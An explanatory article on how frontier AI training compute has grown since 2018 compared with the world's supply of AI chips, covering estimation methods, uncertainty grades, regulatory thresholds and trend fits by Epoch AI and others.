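# Growth of frontier AI training compute since 2018 compared with the total supply of AI compute

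## Training runs, total compute and growth rates

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic performed in a training run, which is a single company's project to produce an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since 2018. The total computing power of all AI chips in operation worldwide has grown two- to threefold a year. This total covers training and all other AI work, such as answering users' questions and choosing which posts appear in a feed. People call both quantities "compute" and often quote one growth rate where they need the other.

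### What a training run is

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. A training run sets these parameters. Computers give the model a passage, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjust the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. They repeat this for trillions of fragments, usually on thousands of chips over weeks or months. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), of the AI developer Anthropic, separates this stage, called pretraining, from a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

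Training compute covers both stages. It leaves out the experiments that the developer ran beforehand, and it leaves out inference, which is the use of the finished model to answer people or do work. (Experiments and training together make up a developer's R&D compute.)

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Much of training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. In the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, each multiply-add counts as two FLOP, which matches how chipmakers usually state the speed of their chips.

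That speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would perform about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Real workloads reach only a fraction of the chip's peak speed, called its utilisation.

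The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that OpenAI used 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate of any model as of December 2026. The last column shows how many H100s, running at peak speed for a full year, would do the same work as each training run.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | H100s running for one year |
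|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 630 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 |

A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute at the time of its release. Epoch AI has used the top ten models for some trends and the top five for others. Policy writers often use "frontier" to mean the most capable models instead, a group that usually overlaps with the largest models but may not be identical.

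### Why forecasters track it

The main reason is that larger training runs have tended to produce better models. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, cites a comparison of 231 language models in which loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was lower for larger runs. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language model performance to scale, and in 2024 it described compute as the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

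Training compute also has practical advantages as a measure for regulators, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, because someone has to reserve the chips. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model, and it tracks cost. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer takes on extra duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the US government's AI Diffusion Framework and forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds. Such forecasts depend directly on how fast training compute grows.

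The link between training compute and capability has loosened since EU legislators drafted the AI Act. At that time, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and a bigger pretraining run fairly reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Erben and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developer used around 20% of the compute after pretraining. More efficient algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. These changes matter little when comparing training runs with the world's supply of chips, because that comparison depends on how much hardware a run occupies and for how long. They do mean that a slowdown in training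 compute would not necessarily slow capability gains by the same amount.

### How to count the world's chips

Aggregate compute supply is the total FLOP that all the world's working AI chips can deliver in a year. Training compute is also measured in FLOP, so dividing the compute of the year's largest training run by that year's supply gives the frontier-run share.

Chips differ a lot in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5, and the older Nvidia A100 as 0.32. The database compares chips at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is about twice as fast as at 16-bit. Most other chips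 speed up by the same factor, so the choice of precision rarely changes the ratios.

A million H100-equivalents running at peak for a year would deliver 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. At peak, 16 million would deliver about 5 × 10^29 FLOP a year, hundreds of times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

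These are theoretical speeds. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while capacity measured in peak 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold over the same period. The H100-equivalent is a reasonable measure of hardware but a poor measure of useful output.

### Stock, sales and why they grow together

The compute stock is the total computing power of AI chips in existence at a given time. New compute, the computing power of the chips sold in a given period, adds to that stock. The amount of new compute depends on how much buyers spend on chips and on price-performance, the peak speed per dollar. This spending is part of the industry's capital expenditure, which also covers other long-lived assets such as data centres and power equipment.

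Published growth rates sometimes refer to the stock and sometimes to new compute. If sales grow steadily, it makes no difference in the long run. Suppose sales grow by a factor g every year and come to N this year. Last year's were N/g, the year before's N/g², and so on. The stock is the sum:

N × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = N × g/(g − 1)

If sales grow 2.5-fold each year (g = 2.5), the stock is 1.67 times the latest year's sales. Because this ratio is constant, the stock also grows 2.5-fold each year.

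When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of it and the latest two years' chips 84%. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because scrapping every chip at the age of four would reduce the total by less than 3%. A constant delay between sale and installation lowers the working stock, by about a fifth for a delay of one quarter, but does not change its growth rate.

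When sales growth changes, the stock's growth rate takes a few years to follow. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while new compute grew 2.7-fold. Working back from 20 million H100-equivalents gives the first two rows below. The other rows show what would happen if new compute grew exactly 2.5-fold a year from 2026 on, and are not a forecast.

| Year | New compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of stock over the year |
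|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× |

The total stock of AI compute can triple in a year while sales grow 2.5-fold, but some published figures treat the two growth rates as the same. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and reported the result, 3.3 times a year, as the growth of capacity. Sales and capacity grow at the same rate when growth is steady, but the inference is less reliable here because new compute grew about sixfold in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) starts in 2024, after that surge, and finds that sales grew 2.5 times a year.

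### Three ways to state a growth rate

Researchers state the same growth rate as a yearly factor, as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For a yearly factor g:

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, lists growth rates of 5× per year for the training compute of frontier language models and 2.5× per year for new compute. At these rates, training compute doubles every 5.2 months and new compute every 9 months. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g, where g is the annual growth factor.

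| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years |

Orders of magnitude are the easiest of these measures to calculate with, because they can be added, whereas factors must be multiplied. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute rose 67-fold, or 1.82 orders of magnitude, in 2.8 years. This is 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or a yearly factor of 4.5. The same calculation from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra gives a yearly factor of only 3.6. Rates based on two hand-picked models are therefore unreliable, and the published trends use many models.

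Doubling times can make the difference between growth rates look smaller than it is. A quantity that grows fivefold a year, doubling about every five months, is 3,125 times as large after five years, compared with about 98 times for one that grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months.

### The part and the whole

The gap between those two numbers, a factor of 32, is the amount by which the frontier-run share would grow over the five years. In general:

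growth in frontier-run share = growth in run size ÷ growth in supply

The compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and the total supply of AI compute grows 2.5-fold, so a frontier run's share of the supply doubles every year. In orders of magnitude, the growth rates are 0.7 and 0.4 a year, and the difference of 0.3 corresponds to a doubling.

The identity is exact, but the result is sensitive to the growth rates used. If runs grow fourfold a year and supply triples, both within the range of published estimates, the share rises by a third each year and about fourfold in five years, compared with 32-fold if runs grow fivefold and supply grows 2.5-fold. To measure how the share has changed in the past, the two rates must also cover the same period. Epoch AI's fivefold figure covers language models since 2020 and its 2.5-fold figure covers chip sales since 2024, so their quotient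 shows only how the share would change if both rates continued.

The largest training run cannot use more than the world's total supply of AI compute. If it used a thousandth of the year's supply and that share doubled annually, after ten years it would need every AI chip in the world, all year. At the slower pair of rates, this would take 24 years. Epoch AI works through a similar case for companies, which use compute for inference and experiments as well as training. Two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples, would hold about 80% within five years.

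The most compute a single training run can use is well below the total supply, because the same chips also have to serve users and run experiments, and most of them belong to other organizations. With a run's share of the supply doubling every year, each halving of this limit means that runs reach it a year sooner. If the limit were an eighth of the supply, they would reach it in seven years instead of ten. After that, the compute used in a single run could grow only as fast as the supply.

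## How the compute of one training run is estimated

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. When they don't, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, outsiders can estimate it by counting the arithmetic operations the training would have needed, or by calculating how many the developer's chips performed in the time available. Amodei and Hernandez used both methods at OpenAI in 2018, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* adopted them for the dataset from which it calculates growth rates.

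### Counting the operations

The first method needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D. (Tokens are the fragments of text, usually a word or part of one, that a language model processes.) For a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the computer runs the text so far through the model to predict the next token. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer works backwards from the error in the prediction to find how each parameter should change. This takes two calculations in every layer, each about as large as that layer's forward pass. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the second finds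 how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer needs to repeat the procedure one layer down. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 per parameter per token.

Updating the parameters also takes arithmetic, but this adds little to the total because it happens only once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens. If the developer trains on the same data twice, its tokens count twice.

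GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but its training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The compute estimate for Qwen3-8B comes from *UberWeb* (2026), which applies the same formula to a dozen open models.

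The formula assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models N should be the number of active parameters, those used to process any one token, so an outsider who knows only the total size can't do the calculation properly. If a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the correct count is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full trillion gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is twenty times too high and enough to put the model over a 10^26 regulatory threshold.

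### Multiplying chips by time

The second method ignores the design of the model:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Developers often report the number of chips and the training time together, as chip-hours. A chip's peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format. Nvidia gives the H100 a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate.

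Utilisation is the hardest input to estimate. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI has a figure for useful utilisation for only 63 of the 3,731 models in the database. For the rest, it uses figures from comparable models of the same period.

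Developers also measure utilisation in two ways. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a hardware utilisation of 57.8% and a model utilisation of 46.2%. Hardware utilisation is higher because it includes repeated arithmetic. To save memory, the training software discards some results of the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. 6ND does not count this repeated work, so using hardware utilisation instead of model utilisation would overstate the run's compute by 25%.

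Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the numbers, because it then doesn't have to guess the utilisation. It counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a comparison with the world's chips has to use their peak speed at the precision the run used. Otherwise the run's share of the total will be off by a factor of two.

### One run, both ways

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, is one of the few very large models with enough published detail for both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6ND comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same number, but it may well have used the same formula, so the match isn't much of a check.

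Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B* lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, equivalent to about 78 days on 16,384 chips. At their peak 16-bit rate, those chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The Llama Team measured a utilisation of 38–43%, depending on the stage of training.

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
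| Nvidia's operation count per token × tokens | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours × peak × 38% | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours × peak × 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours × peak × 43% | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The hardware method gives estimates 10–24% higher than 6ND, and two things probably account for most of the gap. First, 6ND leaves out part of the work in the attention layers, where the model relates each token to the others in the text. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one training sequence of this model. Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the training, and at that length Nvidia's count is 9% higher per token than 6ND. The second row of the table applies Nvidia's count to all 15.6 trillion tokens.

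Second, the chips were not always training. During one 54-day period, the Llama Team recorded 466 interruptions, most of them unexpected, and a single faulty chip could force the whole job to restart. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the published chip-hours include the lost time, assuming 41% utilisation and a 10% loss gives 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, very close to the count that includes attention.

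The two methods also roughly agree for this model's predecessor, Llama 2 70B, for which Epoch AI obtained 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from the formula. Across the handful of models for which Epoch AI compared the methods, the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Training compute estimates are fairly reliable when a developer discloses the inputs. The European Commission accepts either method for the AI Act and, PPC Land reports, allows a 30% margin of error, which both Llama calculations would meet.

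### When the developer discloses nothing

Most of the run sizes in this field come from Epoch AI's database, which has a training compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database only includes models that are reliably documented and have actually been trained. Epoch AI can mark a model as notable for having more than 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, historical importance, or a training cost above both $1 million and 1% of the record. Staff can also add models at their discretion. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI generally prefers the one that used the most compute.

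Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018. The most prominent models are usually added within days of release, while lesser ones can take months. For frontier models, incomplete data is therefore a bigger problem than models being left out.

If a developer gives only some of the numbers, Epoch AI fills in the rest from public information or from typical runs of the time. For example, it might assume that Google used the then-current generation of its own chips. Its GPT-4 estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Dividing a reported cost by an assumed price per chip-hour can also give an estimate of the chip-hours used. Official statements can be too vague to be of much use, and Epoch AI mentions developers who disclose only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

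When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the model's score. In early 2025 Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the results out of its main dataset because they were more speculative.

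This method overestimates training compute when a developer has better data or algorithms, because its model can get the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency. It also advises against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because that would be circular.

### How wide the errors are

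Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence grades, which it defines as 90% confidence intervals. The last column shows each interval for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

| Grade | Margin | Typical evidence | Range around 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | Reported figure, or only the utilisation assumed | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10× | Another important detail missing, such as the number format | 10^24 to 10^26 |
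| Speculative | 31× | Plausible ranges for chips and training time | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI grades GPT-4 as Speculative. Taken literally, that grade puts the model's training compute between 6 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the lower end is only about twice the figure for GPT-3. The actual uncertainty may be smaller, because Epoch AI bases the grade on whichever of training compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain.

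If the uncertainty interval for the compute estimates is taken literally, training compute could have grown anywhere from 1.3-fold to 15-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A fit through dozens of models gives a much more precise growth rate if the errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. An error that changes every model's estimate by the same factor does not affect the growth rate.

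An error that grows over time distorts the estimated growth rate. If estimates were accurate at first but twice the true values four years later, true growth of 4.2-fold a year would look like fivefold growth. This is plausible because Kaplan has said that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

A threefold error in the estimate of a run's compute causes a threefold error in its estimated share of the world's compute. If that share doubles every year, the error shifts the estimated date at which runs reach any given share by about a year and a half.

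### What belongs to the run

Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They consider the exact formula a minor issue when the compute used in training runs grows about fourfold a year, and are more concerned with which activities to include in the count.

Experiments and failed runs are the clearest omission. Epoch AI recommends leaving out the trial versions that a developer trains before settling on a design, partly because developers seldom report them. A large run that fails and never yields a documented model doesn't appear in the database. The experiments that the Llama Team used to choose Llama 3's size each took no more than 10^22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the final run, but a company's experiments can still add up to a large total.

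Other models in the same family have separate entries, if they have entries at all. Meta used 39.3 million chip-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1, 27% more than for the largest alone.

Definitions of training compute differ on whether to include fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, arguing that scaling laws describe pretraining compute and that remeasuring a model after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. The AI Act's Recital 111 includes both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, as do the European Commission's guidelines (2025), according to PPC Land. Epoch AI's definition includes pretraining and fine-tuning but does not mention synthetic data.

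Including the compute used to generate synthetic training data can raise the estimate substantially. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. If the generating model is as large as the model being trained, and the developer uses every token once, generation adds a third to the training compute. If the generating model is three times as large, the total doubles.

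Models built on earlier models cause some double counting. Epoch AI includes a base model's compute in the total for any model built on it, so the total covers everything that went into the model. But if a developer reuses last year's base, this year's figure includes last year's compute, and comparing it with this year's supply would overstate the run's share. Adding up the figures for several models built on the same base would also count that base several times. In at least one analysis of frontier trends, Epoch AI excluded models fine-tuned from a base. EU regulators face a related question about who is responsible for a modified model, and The Stack reports that a company modifying someone else's model comes under the rules for general-purpose models only if it uses more than a third of the original's compute.

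### Reinforcement learning

When Heim and Koessler wrote, leaving out everything after pretraining seemed harmless because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The growth of reinforcement learning has weakened the case for leaving out later training. It has also made operation counting less reliable, because 6ND applies to training that makes one forward and one backward pass over each token of a fixed dataset.

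In reinforcement learning, the model first has to produce the text that it will learn from. It writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the computer then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. A rough count has to separate the two steps:

compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens generated + 6 × N × tokens trained on

Scoring the attempts with another model adds forward passes. Developers rarely need to keep every attempt, so they can generate many times as many tokens as they train on. Outsiders usually don't know how many tokens were generated or how many were used for training.

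Meta trained Llama 3 partly with a simpler relative of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a second model picked the best one for further training. If the answers are equally long and the developer trains on the chosen answer once, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of that answer, and generating all the candidates takes 20 to 60. Applying 6ND to the final dataset counts only the training, so it would miss 77% to 91% of the compute in this step. The step was small for Llama 3, so the omission barely changes the total, but it could be serious for a model with a long reinforcement learning stage.

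Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind, from its main frontier trend because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

Chip-hours can be used to estimate the compute of reinforcement learning when token counts are missing, but converting them to FLOP requires an assumption about utilisation. Because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, chips often spend more of this stage waiting for memory than they do in pretraining, in which case assuming the usual 30–50% utilisation would overestimate the FLOP. Chip-hours are still more useful than FLOP for comparing a run with the world's supply, since a chip that is waiting for memory isn't available for anything else.

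## Where the figure of five to six times a year comes from

Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Other fits to much the same data give anything from twofold to nearly tenfold. Each of these numbers is the slope of a line fitted to compute estimates for many models. They differ mainly because analysts chose different models and starting years.

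### How to fit a growth rate

The analyst first picks a set of models, such as all notable ones or the ten largest at any time. Each model becomes a point on a graph, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its training compute on the vertical axis. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on such a graph:

log₁₀ (training compute) = a + b × release date in years

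The values of a and b are those that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so a slope of 0.7 means fivefold growth each year.

Analysts often measure the uncertainty of the slope with a method called the bootstrap. They draw models at random from their list, with some repeated and others left out, and fit the line again. After a thousand rounds, the middle 90% of the slopes is the 90% confidence interval. In its 2022 paper, Epoch AI also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two in each round, to allow for errors in the estimates. These intervals don't account for the choice of models or starting year, which can affect the slope more than the uncertainty the bootstrap measures.

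Growth may also have changed pace during the period. To test for this, analysts fit other shapes: a line with a kink, where the slope changes on some date, or a line with a jump, where it breaks off and resumes at a different level. A more flexible shape always fits at least as closely, so they compare shapes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a penalty for complexity. Apart from a constant,

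BIC = n × ln (average squared error) + k × ln n

where n is the number of models and k the number of adjustable quantities, such as slopes and break dates. Lower is better. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats a difference below 2 as insignificant and one between 5 and 10 as strong evidence. Cross-validation is a different check, in which the analyst fits the line to nine-tenths of the models and measures how well it predicts the rest.

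### From tenfold to fourfold

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, gave the first widely quoted growth rate. It found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold a year. The analysis covered 15 relatively well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. An addendum found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, close to Moore's law.

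OpenAI thought the trend could well last several more years. Most AI chips were then running finished models, so companies could move some of them to training, and they could also afford to buy far more. But the pace did not hold. Epoch AI's 2022 paper cites a 2021 estimate that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier.

The same paper covers 123 systems, split into groups. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, or 1.5-fold growth a year. From 2010 to early 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for most models, or 4.3-fold growth a year. For a small group of exceptionally large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, it doubled every 9.9 months, or only 2.3-fold growth a year.

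That last figure is lower than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales of AI chips since 2024. If the largest runs had kept growing at that rate, their share of the world's compute would not be rising now. But the figure rested on 16 models, which Epoch AI first picked out by eye. It then set a statistical cut-off to match its selection, counting a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Lower cut-offs gave doubling times of up to 11.6 months. The paper warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise and that the division between large-scale and regular models was uncertain.

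Epoch AI could still reproduce OpenAI's result for the period OpenAI had studied. Across 31 models in Epoch AI's own dataset, training compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to the end of 2017, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Epoch AI's preferred explanation for the slower growth that followed was that a few companies had started spending far more than everyone else around 2015. A trend line that starts with ordinary models and ends with those companies' models is steeper than the growth among ordinary models, and it can't stay that steep once the jump in spending is over.

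### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98. It also replaced the statistical cut-off with a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest ever when it was released. The table gives the main results.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
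| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, after a kink, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest, after a kink, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models, after a kink | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

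Epoch AI summarised these results as growth of four to five times a year. For frontier models, the data gave growth of 5.3 times a year since 2010 under the new rule, but would have given 3.7 under the old cut-off.

Using the top ten rather than some other number, by contrast, hardly affects the growth rate. Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, and the rate since 2010 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. In a separate analysis of the causes of growth, Epoch AI also found similar slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15.

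Training compute grew at comparable rates at individual companies, though the intervals are wide because each has released few large models. For top models, it grew 5.3-fold a year at OpenAI (interval 2.5 to 10.2), 4.9-fold at Google DeepMind (3.8 to 6.1) and 7.1-fold at Meta (4.8 to 10.1). For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, the rate was 10.9-fold a year, but the interval was 4 to 63 because there were only five models. Intervals are also wide for short periods. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI estimated 4.4-fold growth a year (1.5 to 11.8).

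A later Epoch AI page extends the trend for notable models to September 2025, using data on 428 models. The headline growth rate is 4.4 times a year, but the results table lists 4.7, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Both are a little above the 2024 figure.

### The slowdown around 2018

The growth rate of 5.3 times a year for frontier models is an average over a period in which growth probably slowed. The next table shows how Epoch AI compared different shapes for the trend. A negative number in the third column means that the more complex shape scores better on BIC than a straight line.

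| Models | Shape | BIC compared with a straight line | Cross-validation error | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable | Straight | 0 | 3.27 | 4.1× |
| | Kink | +6.2 | 3.27 | 5.6× |
| | Jump | +9.5 | 3.28 | 4.6× |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | Straight | 0 | 0.74 | 5.3× |
| | Kink | −37.9 | 0.63 | 3.3× |
| | Jump | −44.2 | 0.60 | 4.4× |
| Ten largest, without them | Straight | 0 | 0.53 | 5.3× |
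| | Kink | −20.9 | 0.51 | 4.2× |
| | Jump | −19.2 | 0.54 | 4.8× |
| Ten largest language models | Straight | 0 | 0.51 | 10.0× |
| | Kink | −14.9 | 0.42 | 5.0× |
| | Jump | −15.5 | 0.44 | 6.7× |

A straight line fits notable models as a whole well enough, but a line with a break has a much better BIC score for the ten largest, including in every bootstrap sample. Epoch AI also tried a curve in which growth keeps speeding up, which fitted the frontier models much worse than a straight line.

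The evidence is weaker than the BIC scores suggest. Without the two AlphaGo models, a line with a kink predicts the compute of held-out models barely better than a straight line does, and a line with a jump does slightly worse. BIC also assumes that the models are independent, which is not quite true. For example, Epoch AI's database has separate entries for Google's PaLM, Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, although they share the same pretrained model.

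It is also hard to tell whether growth simply slowed to 4.2 times a year (a kink) or the frontier dropped below its old path in 2018 (a jump). In the second case, compute then grew 4.8 times a year, with an interval of 3.8 to 6.0, which is most of the earlier pace. The date of the kink is equally uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

A few months before, Lohn had found a slowdown in Epoch AI's data as of November 2023. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and a kinked line fit them better than a straight one by 32 points of BIC. He illustrated the slowdown with OpenAI's models, which took about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 500 days from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1,000 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimates, training compute rose about 110-fold, 160-fold and 70-fold over those gaps, so the increases did not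 grow enough to make up for the longer waits.

Epoch AI considers Lohn's selection rule more sensitive to outliers than its own. One very large model raises the threshold for later models, which excludes smaller ones that would otherwise have been part of the trend. But both rules give the same qualitative result, so the slowdown is less likely to be an artefact of either.

The cause of the slowdown is less clear. Lohn suspected that developers were becoming reluctant to pay for larger runs because each tenfold increase in spending brought a smaller improvement. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that before 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Once developers saw that scaling worked, they could quickly use more of that power, until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI's 2022 paper had also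 suggested the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed as possible causes.

If diminishing returns caused the slowdown, growth should have kept slowing as runs became more expensive. Under Epoch AI's explanation, growth could have dropped once to a lower but steady rate, which fits the data to May 2024 better. Under either explanation, growth before 2018 is a poor guide to later growth.

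### The two AlphaGo models

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have an outsized effect on these fits. Both date from late 2017, close to the break, and in the estimates Epoch AI used in 2024, their training compute was far above that of other models of the time. High points there make the line steeper before the break and flatter after it, so including them lowers the estimate of recent growth from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI leaves both out of its preferred fit because of their simulated games.

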